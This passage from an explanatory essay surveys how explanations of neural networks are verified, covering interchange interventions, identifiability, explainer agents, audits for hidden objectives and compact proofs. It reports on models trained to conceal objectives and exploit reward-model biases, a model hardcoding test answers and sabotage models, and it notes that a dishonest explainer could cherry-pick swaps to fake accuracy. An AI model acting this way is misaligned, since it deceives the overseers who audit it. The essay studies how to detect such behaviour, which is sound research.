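If an explainer claims only that the answer depends on $a$, $b$ and $c$, two inputs are interchangeable only when all three numbers match, so scrubbing replaces every value with an identical one and recovers 100 percent. Similarly, the whole network counts as a perfectly faithful circuit. In the experiment by Pîslar and colleagues, the hypothesis that some part of the layer determines the full sum had perfect IIA at every layer but gave no information about the order of the additions.

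A verifier must therefore require some simplification as well as accuracy. It can limit the number of parts or connections in a circuit, or count the distinctions that an explanation of an algorithm keeps. The claim that a part holds $a+b$ sorts the 100 possible pairs $(a,b)$ into 19 groups, whereas the claim that "everything matters" keeps all 100 separate.

Explanations can be simple in different ways, though. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description and the length of the shortest program that could produce it. One of their criteria subtracts a complexity measure $k(E)$ from the log-probability that explanation $E$ gives to the observed data:

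$$\log P(\text{data}\mid E)-k(E)$$

They call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit raises this quantity. The ranking can depend on the choice of $k$. For example, a circuit with three parts that each take a page to describe might rank above one with ten simple parts if $k$ counts parts, but below it if $k$ measures description length.

Pîslar and colleagues measure how many inputs an explanation covers. They combine several algorithms and assign each input to one of them, or to a trivial claim if none fits. The explanation's strength is the share of inputs assigned to an algorithm. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, one pair of algorithms covered 75 percent of the inputs with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), while neither alone covered more than half. The strength score doesn't account for how complicated the assignment is, so a long list of which algorithm applies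 to which input could score well without giving a reader a general rule.

### Errors that cancel

A false hypothesis can also pass because its errors cancel out. Suppose the addition network gives the correct sum when $c$ is even and refuses to answer when $c$ is odd, but an explainer claims that its output always represents the correct sum. For (1, 2, 3), scrubbing can replace the network's output with its output on any other input that adds up to 6. If that input has an even $c$, the scrubbed network answers correctly where the real one would refuse. The reverse can happen when the original input has an even $c$. These changes balance exactly, so both networks are right 50 percent of the time, and the recovered performance is 100 percent even though the claim is false for half of all inputs.

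Interchange interventions would reveal the mistake, because they compare each output with a specific prediction. An output swapped in from another input would match the predicted sum only when that input had an even $c$, so the IIA would be 50 percent. Comparing the scrubbed and original outputs on each input would also reveal it.

Redwood Research describes cases in which scrubbing makes a model look better than it is. Suppose two parts of the addition network always add the same error, either +1 or −1 depending on the input. Together they shift the answer by 2, for a squared error of 4. If scrubbing takes their values from different inputs, the errors cancel half the time, and the average squared error falls to 2. That improvement could hide an omission elsewhere in the explanation that raises the average squared error by 2.

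Leaving out a mechanism that suppresses a useful shortcut can have the same effect. The mechanism may help when the shortcut would give a wrong answer, but it only hurts performance on test inputs where the shortcut works.

The researchers suggest letting an adversary add whatever details to the hypothesis change the score most. In the example with two errors, the adversary could require that both parts take their values from the same input. The squared error would return to 4, exposing the omission. But an adversary that checks only the average wouldn't catch the odd and even example, because adding the detail that odd values of $c$ cause refusals would leave the score at 50 percent.

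### Agents that propose and test mechanisms

Recent AI agents run some of these interventions themselves. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026) presents HYVE, an agent that explains a given circuit one component at a time. HYVE examines the component's activations, forms a hypothesis about its role, and writes a plan stating which results would support or refute that hypothesis. It then runs the intervention and decides whether to accept the hypothesis. If it rejects the hypothesis, it can propose another, with a limit of three hypotheses per component.

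Removing the intervention step lowered the share of circuits whose overall task the agent identified, from 83 to 69 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the underlying model and from 75 to 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Many of the tests were weak, however. Human raters scored the plans for a sample of 17 components from 0 to 2 on whether the experiment would test the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.24, but only 52 percent of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93 percent of Claude's. One agent proposed that a component detects spam by combining information from earlier tokens. Its plan tested whether the component affected spam detection, but not whether it did so by combining information from earlier tokens, so a pass would have supported only part of the explanation.

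An agent may skip intervention if no procedure requires it. When Claude Code, a general coding agent running on the same Claude model, was given 31 of the circuits, it performed a causal intervention on only 15. For another 12 it relied on observation, and for the other 4 it inferred the task from examples without loading the network. It still identified the tasks as often as HYVE did, so a correct description of a task is poor evidence that the agent tested how the network performs it.

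The researchers also tried HYVE on a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. The circuit has ten components, some of which look important but have little causal effect. Human raters judged eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions correct and two partly correct. They judged one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's descriptions correct, two partly correct and seven wrong. Gemini often described activations that only correlate with the answer as causes of it, even though it had the tools to test whether they were.

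In HYVE, the same language model proposes the hypothesis, designs the test and interprets the result, so its acceptance decisions aren't an independent check. In the addition network, activations that hold $a+b+c$ will pass as $a+b$ on every swap between inputs with the same $c$, so a dishonest language model could choose only those swaps and report an accuracy of 100 percent. It would be safer for the language model to submit an algorithm and a map, and for a separate procedure to choose the swaps.

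Such a procedure might lose little if the agent doesn't choose the experiments. Haklay and colleagues compared an agent that designed its own patching experiments with a simpler system that was given the results of patches from randomly chosen prompts. The two agreed with published explanations about equally often. However, the underlying model had apparently memorised at least one of the published circuits, so the comparison may understate how much well-chosen experiments help.

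## Different explanations that pass the same intervention tests

In the addition network, a swap could distinguish whether a part holds $a+b$ or only $a$, because the two claims predict different outputs. Passing such a test counts against every claim that would have failed it, but other claims might have passed too. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine it uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. In networks small enough for an exhaustive search, the explanations were almost never identifiable.

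### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for logic gates such as AND and OR that its neurons could be computing. They found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

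Many explanations can pass the same tests partly because a neuron can take many values, while a logic gate outputs only 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.3 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If outputs above 0.15 count as 1, the neuron computes OR, but if the cutoff is 0.6, it computes AND.

These interpretations only had to fit the activations on ordinary inputs. For a stricter test, the researchers took two algorithms for XOR and tried every way of matching their steps to neurons. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including at least one for each algorithm.

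Some passing explanations differ only slightly. In another XOR network, one explanation used OR and "not both", while a second used AND and "neither". They referred to the same two neurons and differed only in which state of each neuron they called 1. But other explanations differed on which neuron held the OR.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect match.

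Changes to training made less difference. Networks trained on several gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline stopped at about four gates. Training to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of algorithms that passed. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

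### Larger networks

Nobody can search a large network exhaustively for explanations, but finding two that pass the same tests is enough to show that neither is unique. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Each of these could be combined with any working circuit in the earlier layers.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-2 on indirect object identification, a standard task in which the model should continue "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". The researchers searched for a circuit that performs the task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500 in the model, and shared only 96. Two random circuits of those sizes would share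 about 46. Each circuit got every test sentence right with all other connections set to zero.

However, removing either circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46 percent, no better than guessing between the two names, even though more than 90 percent of the other circuit remained. A circuit that can do the task alone is therefore not necessarily a backup for the full model. The search also selects connections for their ability to do the task, so it may assemble circuits that the full model never uses in that form. Results can also depend on the ablation method. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

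That paper tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different but interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. Conversely, a single faithful circuit can combine several mechanisms that the model uses on different examples of the same task, according to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026).

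### When the map does the computing

In distributed alignment search, researchers train a map that rewrites the network's activations as the algorithm's variables. After a swap, the inverse of the map turns the variables back into activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can be fitted perfectly to any network, given five assumptions:

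- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps into its layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps that use values from real inputs, as interchange interventions do. Its assumptions are fairly mild. For example, the researchers proved that the second assumption holds almost surely for untrained transformers, if one ignores rounding.

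Suppose the addition network computes $b+c$ first and never represents $a+b$. An early layer still contains all three numbers, so a map can rewrite its activations as the list $(a+b,\;a,\;c)$. For the input (1, 2, 3), the list is (3, 1, 3). Replacing the first entry with 4 + 5, from the input (4, 5, 6), gives (9, 1, 3). The inverse map turns this list into the layer's normal activations for (1, 8, 3), and the network outputs 12, as predicted by the false explanation that it computes $a+b$ first.

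The claim that the network computes $a+b$ passes, even though the map added $a$ and $b$ and the network only answered a different addition problem in its usual way. Some swaps, such as a sum of 18 with $a=1$, have no matching input. For these, the map can produce any other activation that leads to the right answer, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists.

Sutter and colleagues tried to train such a map, since a proof that one exists doesn't mean anyone can find it. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. The proposed algorithm finds which of two names is repeated, then picks the other. With a neural network as the map, IIA reached 100 percent on models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to 100 percent only on a fully trained model.

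Another experiment used a small network trained to follow one of two algorithms for a logic task. With a linear map, the right algorithm scored about 100 percent and the wrong one about 65 percent. With the more powerful map, both scored 100 percent, so the test could no longer show which algorithm the network had learned.

### A pathway that is normally inactive

Even a single direction in the activations can give a misleading result. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number $x$ through three hidden units:

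$$h=(x,\;0,\;x),\qquad y=2h_2+h_3$$

The first unit has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always 0, and the third carries the signal. Now patch the direction that points equally along the first two units, using the value from another input $x'$:

$$h_{\text{patched}}=\Big(\tfrac{x+x'}{2},\;\tfrac{x'-x}{2},\;x\Big),\qquad y=(x'-x)+x=x'$$

With $x=1$ and $x'=5$, the hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5, as it would be if the patched direction carried the input. But the patch used the difference in the first unit to activate the second, which is inactive in every normal run.

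Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small, again on indirect object identification. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47 percent, although patching the whole layer slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers, the reduction fell to 13.5 percent. For comparison, they tested a direction in the running total that all layers add to, where earlier work had traced the signal. Patching this direction reduced the preference by 141 percent, so the model now favoured the wrong name on average, and the reduction was still 128 percent after the same removal.

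Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this check also rejects correct explanations. In the copying network, they applied it to the third unit, which does carry the signal. The removal left only 20 percent of the effect, so the patched output was 1.8 instead of 5. They also note that patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of about half the preference is still significant, because several components often contribute to the same signal.

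I think the dispute is partly about what the explanation claims.

The patch confirms that changing this direction changes the answer, but it can't by itself confirm that the network normally sends its signal this way. Checking whether the patched activations occur in normal runs doesn't settle that question either. Patching only the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), which the copying network never produces by itself.

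### Ways to rule out more explanations

Restricting the map to linear functions prevents it from doing arbitrary computation, but the verifier may then reject a true explanation if the network encodes a variable non-linearly. False explanations can still pass. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that has one direction for the gender of a sentence's subject and an unrelated direction that makes the next verb singular or plural. A linear map can join the two, so that swapping "man" for "woman" changes "is" to "are". The model then appears to choose the verb by gender. Distributed alignment search found such false features in real models, for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

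Requiring a minimal circuit rules out the claim that every part of the network matters, but several small circuits may still pass the tests. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Chen and colleagues found a circuit for indirect object identification with only three connections. They could exclude any one of the three and still find another good circuit.

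*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* takes another approach, comparing a circuit with random circuits of the same size. If the circuit preserves the model's behaviour no better than most random ones, its good score means little. Two very different circuits could both beat the random ones, so passing this test doesn't show that a circuit is unique.

A circuit can pass an intervention test without being specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined five models and identified the components that recurred across examples of each task. Removing these components reduced accuracy more than removing random sets of the same size, but the circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLPs. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their tasks but varied too much between examples to describe a task in general. A useful extra control is therefore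 to remove the circuit found for one task and measure how much accuracy falls on other tasks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends the random-network control for interpretability methods, including causal tests. The title refers to a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead fish. This control would have revealed the perfect scores on untrained Pythia models, but the paper calls it a low bar because it does not help choose between explanations of a trained network.

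Held-out inputs can help if they differ enough from the ones used to fit the map. In the 2025 experiments on Pythia, the test sentences were new but reused names from the sentences used to fit the map. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, even the powerful map failed on the untrained model. On the trained model it still scored 100 percent, and a linear map did reasonably well. The new names separated a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't. But in the logic experiment, both algorithms passed on new inputs of the same kind, so success on held-out inputs doesn't always identify the right algorithm.

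### Accepting more than one explanation

Two explanations can differ without contradicting each other. "The network adds three numbers" and a description of what each attention head contributes may both be true, at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but the explanations they count have the same purpose and the same level of detail. They note that one could accept several explanations even then, as long as each makes correct predictions. Physicists do this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but predict the same results.

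Wu and colleagues give a simple example of a network with more than one correct description. A network that computes $x-x+x$ copies its input, and either the first $x$ or the last can be described as carrying that input to the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation as a simplified model for answering a stated set of questions, with a measured error rate. Where several mechanisms could each produce the behaviour, it suggests using more targeted interventions to distinguish them.

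On this view, a verifier that accepts two different explanations hasn't made a mistake if both predict the tested interventions correctly. But some uses of an explanation require more than correct predictions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where a network represents each variable, which anyone monitoring a variable needs to know. A developer who disables a circuit to remove a dangerous ability needs to know that no other circuit can provide it, and a perfect score for the first circuit isn't evidence of that.

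## Trying explainers on models whose answer is known

When several explanations of a network pass the same tests, usually nobody knows which one is right. But researchers can build a network around a mechanism they chose, give it to an explainer, and compare the explainer's account with that mechanism.

Trying an explainer on models whose answer is known tests the explainer, and only indirectly the explanations it writes later. Hospitals check laboratories similarly, by sending them samples whose diagnosis is already known. A laboratory that gets 95 of 100 right has earned some trust, but its next result is still unchecked, and the trust is misplaced if the next sample is unlike the earlier ones.

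### Mechanisms built into the weights

The most exact known answers come from models built from programs. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns short programs into transformer weights without any training. One program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. In the compiled network, an MLP marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks. If an explainer attributes the averaging to the MLP, its explanation is wrong.

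Compiled weights, however, don't look much like trained ones. Tracr normally gives each variable its own dimensions, so its networks have none of the superposition that makes real networks hard to read. InterpBench (2024) trains its networks, using a stricter version of the method from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. The network learns to respond as a chosen algorithm predicts when internal values in the planned circuit are swapped, and to ignore swaps outside that circuit. The weights are more natural, but people still designed the circuit.

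An explainer can be marked wrong unfairly even when the answer key is exact. Méloux and colleagues found many accounts of the same small XOR network that passed every swap. If researchers had planted one of them, an explainer that returned another would fail, although its account might predict the results of the interventions just as well.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) mostly uses ordinary language models on tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. It compares methods for finding circuits and for locating an algorithm's variables. Nobody has a complete answer key for these models, so most of the benchmark's scores come from intervention tests and share those tests' weaknesses. SAE features were no better than plain neurons for locating variables.

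### Exact answers from a model checker

For some explanations, software can calculate the facts that a true account must respect. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, did this for explanations of policies, which are rules that choose an action in each state of a game or process. A model checker works through every state of a small environment and computes

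$$V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a),\qquad Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here $V(s)$ is the best achievable probability of reaching the goal from state $s$, $Q(s,a)$ is that probability if the first action is $a$, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance that the action leads to state $s'$.

Suppose that on an icy grid, moving right reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends in a hole, while moving down leads to a square from which the best play reaches the goal with probability 0.9. The explanation "It moved right because that gave the best chance" is then false, and the verifier can reject it without asking another language model.

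Gross and Spieker asked three language models questions of this kind in seven environments, favouring states where a mistake seemed likely. The questions included which action is best, which of two states is safer and whether a group of states contains a dead end. Qwen3.5 passed 85 percent of the tests, Gemma 4 31B passed 70 percent and the small Gemma 3 1B passed 43 percent. Random answers passed 51 percent.

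The grading is exact, but it covers only structured answers about the best possible behaviour, not free-text accounts of why a particular policy acted as it did. A policy can choose the best action for a strange reason, so an explainer that correctly identifies the best action may still get the reason wrong. Gross and Spieker treat passing as a necessary condition for faithful explanations, and hope the scores indicate how far to trust the same explainers where a model checker can't be used.

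The results give some reason to doubt that hope. Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the river-crossing puzzle with the wolf, the goat and the cabbage, and 0.98 on the water-jug puzzle. On a job-scheduling task, where random answers scored 0.53, it scored 0.59. The model had probably seen many solutions to the two famous puzzles in training.

### Models with something to hide

Developers care most about whether a model has a hidden objective. In tests for this, researchers know what they trained the model to do but not which mechanism it learned, so they have a less complete answer to check explanations against. In a 2025 experiment, four teams of people investigated a model with a concealed objective, and three identified the objective.

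Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave a version of this task to AI agents. The target was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the networks that score answers during training, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal why. An agent succeeded only if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting documented biases, so noticing that it added chocolate to recipes was not enough.

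In this game, agents with natural language autoencoders (NLAs) won 12 to 15 percent of the time without access to the training data, compared with under 3 percent for agents without NLAs. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) didn't reliably help. The NLA's own training data contained nothing about the invented study, but the NLA began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it started with some information about the study.

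Several choices affected the result. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer included individual biases but not the idea of reward-model bias that connects them. Agents that could search only the pretraining data often typed "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately, so the NLA was closer to a distraction for them. The researchers had also changed an earlier grading rubric to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which seems reasonable but favours tools that produce such evidence. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously. Even with the best tool, agents without the training data failed at least 85 percent of the time, so an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model is hiding nothing.

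Testing an explainer on a single model gives limited evidence of its reliability. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either documents that described it or transcripts that showed it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate good answers or by a method that also penalised confessions. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

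With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent and didn't look inside the model at all. A helper model wrote many fragments of raw text, and the target continued them outside its usual chat format. The five tools that used the model's internals included SAEs and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

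| How the behaviour was planted | Trained to imitate good answers | Also penalised for confessing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts showing it | About 0 | −3.8 points |

These averages conceal some large gains. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. Conversation alone exposed it in 1 run out of 16, SAEs in 8 and activation oracles in 14. (A tool that put words in the model's mouth, with no access to its internals, managed 15.)

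The agents often failed to use relevant evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. The SAE found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Steering models towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3 percent, because the steered models' answers often included false admissions of misalignment, which the agents then pursued. The benchmark therefore measures the tool and agent together, and a better agent might get better results with the same tool.

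### What a success rate leaves out

An AuditBench agent submits ten guesses and succeeds if any one of them is right. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so there are no clean models for comparison. The score therefore measures how often the agent finds a real problem, but not how often it reports one that doesn't exist.

False alarms matter a lot when real problems are rare. Suppose one model in 100 has a hidden objective, and an auditor flags 58 percent of those models but also 5 percent of the rest. Among 10,000 models, the auditor raises 58 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only about one alarm in ten is correct.

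Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included benign models when they tested Anthropic's audit. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two benign ones. But the sabotage models had not been trained to conceal this, and the test included only two benign models. An auditor that wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both of them one time in four.

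### Published findings as the answer key

One can also ask an explainer to redo analyses that people have already published, instead of planting an answer. Haklay and colleagues tested their circuit-analysis agent on six such analyses of small language models. The models' tasks included indirect object identification, completing acronyms and tracking which box holds which item. The agent received the components of each circuit, described what each one did and grouped those with similar roles. GPT-5 then matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the roles in the original paper.

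Both the agent and the simpler one-pass system, which didn't choose its own experiments, looked competitive with the human experts, though they rarely agreed with the experts completely. The matching was also fairly loose, because GPT-5 had to pick a published role for every description, and one circuit had only two roles to choose from.

Some of the disagreements probably came from errors in the papers. In those cases, an agent loses points for describing a head correctly. The "previous-token head" in Pythia-160M, for example, usually gives some other token the most attention. In the box-tracking circuit, the original paper labelled a large group of heads as fetching the contents of the right box, but several of them didn't do so consistently.

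Agreement with a published explanation can also mislead, because the explainer may have seen the paper in training. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the circuit for indirect object identification, it listed specific heads and their roles without running an experiment. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. The agent's ordinary work showed no sign of this recall, since it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the paper's terms, and still made mistakes. For the box-tracking circuit, Claude didn't claim knowledge of the paper but guessed an algorithm much like the published one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem in their auditing game by choosing an auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that had no knowledge of the paper about the original model.

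To see how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted its evidence. They shuffled the results of each experiment and mixed them with the real ones:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{real result}+\alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

An agent working from memory alone should do equally well at any noise level $\alpha$. Accuracy fell substantially once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, so the agent must have been using the evidence. Accuracy barely changed at lower noise levels, which could be because the agent relied on memory or because the real results remained visible through the noise. At $\alpha=0.7$, a token's true probability of 0.8 still contributes 0.24 to the noisy result, which may be enough to recognise.

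### Swapping weights instead of consulting a key

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. For each pair of heads, they swapped the weights that determine where a head attends and, separately, the weights that determine what it copies from there. They measured how much each swap changed the next-token probabilities and averaged the two results to get a distance between the heads.

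A good grouping puts heads that are close together in the same group. If $a$ is a head's average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group, its silhouette score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A head at an average distance of 0.1 from its own group and 0.2 from the nearest other group scores 0.5. A negative score means the head is closer on average to another group than to its own. The table gives average scores for the five circuits that Haklay and colleagues report.

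| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups | One-pass system's groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both automated systems beat random grouping, but the experts usually did better. Results varied a lot between runs. The agent's best grouping of the acronym circuit scored 0.30, above the experts' 0.16, although the agent's average across runs on that circuit was slightly negative. In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores agreed more with the published ones. The exception was the circuit in Pythia-160M, the model with the doubtful previous-token head.

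The swap test runs on the target model itself, so memorising a paper helps only if the paper's groups are right. But the test scores only the groups, so an agent could exchange the descriptions of two groups, making both false, and get the same score. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

### How far a track record transfers

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, because researchers often add them by briefly training a model on little else. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 61 models with about a billion parameters each. Every model had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food or bringing up submarines in military contexts. The researchers used seven training methods, adjusted so that different versions of a quirk showed up about equally often.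 Otherwise, a tool might do better on one version because the quirk was stronger.

How well the tools worked still depended heavily on the training method, and the method that made quirks easiest to find often differed between quirks and between tools. Fairly consistently, quirks were harder to find when the researchers worked them into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural quirk would arise. Quirks that a model picked up by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder still. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that success on current models with planted quirks is doubtful evidence about natural ones. I think a tool's failures on these models are more informative than its successes, since a tool that misses an artificially easy quirk will probably miss harder ones too. Behaviours that only a rare trigger reveals are even harder to find.

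Activation oracles can build a good track record without doing what their users assume. Much of an oracle's training consists of predicting the text just before or after the token whose activation it is given, as Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* explains. It may therefore answer a question by recovering the nearby words and paraphrasing them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports three tests in which paraphrasing nearby words could not help, and released oracles for Qwen3 models performed at or near chance on all of them. When asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written it, one oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem.

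An oracle can also answer from its own general knowledge, but tests with secret words can rule this out. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), the oracle's input is identical for all 20 secret words apart from the activations, so the oracle can't consistently get the words right without reading them.

Training an oracle on the model under investigation can make the oracle miss what it is meant to find. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that could no longer detect a hidden concept after being fine-tuned on the model that had it. This doesn't always happen, since the NLA in Anthropic's auditing game also started from the misaligned model and still identified the hidden motive. But the problem can be hard to avoid, because a developer auditing a natural behaviour may have no earlier version of the model without that behaviour to train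 the oracle on instead.

The most direct test of transfer uses behaviours that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an agent search a model's responses to real users' prompts for surprising behaviour, then edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong output range for a short function called `randomNum(max, min)`. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, it gave 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names were apparently the cause, because the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after the agent changed the names to `a` and `b`.

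Such experiments provide an answer key without planting anything, and each investigation costs one to two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it had moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it alone if the shift was at most 15. Opus could also question an activation oracle, read an NLA's descriptions or look up SAE features.

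None of the three tools made predictions better than reading the conversation alone. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and it still held after Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings. The tools influenced the predictions, but they misled Opus about as often as they helped. Their outputs usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour but almost never connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the NLA's text stated a causal link between the detail and the behaviour in only 0.6 percent of cases.

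Barez and colleagues cite this result when claiming that current tools such as activation oracles bring interpretability agents no clear gains. That claim is too broad for AuditBench, where oracles helped a lot with some models. The two tests also involve different tasks. In AuditBench the target is hiding something, whereas in the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues the conversation often contains good clues about the cause, so the tools have less to add. The lack of any gain could therefore come from the different task as well as from the switch to natural behaviour. Separating these two explanations would take a set of naturally occurring hidden motives with known answers, which nobody has.

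## Compact proofs built from explanations

Even when an explainer has done well on planted answers, its next explanation is still untested. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to test individual explanations without trusting the explainer. They use the explanation to construct a proof that the target model answers at least a certain share of its inputs correctly. An explanation that captures more allows a shorter proof of the same guarantee.

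### A program and a theorem

The proof has two parts. A program $C$ reads the model's weights and computes a number. A theorem then states that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are:

$$C(M')\le \text{accuracy}(M')\quad\text{for every model } M' \text{ of the same design}$$

Running $C$ on the target model gives a guaranteed lower bound on its accuracy, and the record of that run completes the proof. This record is far longer than the theorem, so Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by counting the run's arithmetic operations.

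The explanation guides the design of the program. If the explanation includes the claim that some part of the network hardly matters, the program still accounts for that part by quickly calculating an upper limit on the harm it could do. This limit is small only if the claim is roughly true. If the claim is false, the limit is large and the program certifies fewer inputs, so its guarantee is weaker but still true.

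In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) explicitly require that a verifier given the explanation as separate text return a valid bound whatever that text contains. Otherwise an explainer could submit "the accuracy is 100 percent" and the verifier might return that figure as its bound.

This makes compact proofs the soundest of the tests. The guarantee holds even if the explainer is careless or dishonest, as long as the theorem is right and the computer runs the program correctly. Compact proofs do much worse on completeness, because a true explanation can easily produce a weak bound.

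A high bound alone doesn't show that anyone understands the model, because running the model on every input gives a perfect bound without any explanation. The verifier must therefore also consider the proof's length, so that an explanation can't pass by claiming that everything in the network matters. In AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), a podcast interview, Gross describes the proofs as a way to measure how much an explanation compresses a model. The test covers only the claims that the program uses, so if an explainer adds a story about why the network learned its method, the proof is no evidence for it.

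### Finding the largest of four numbers

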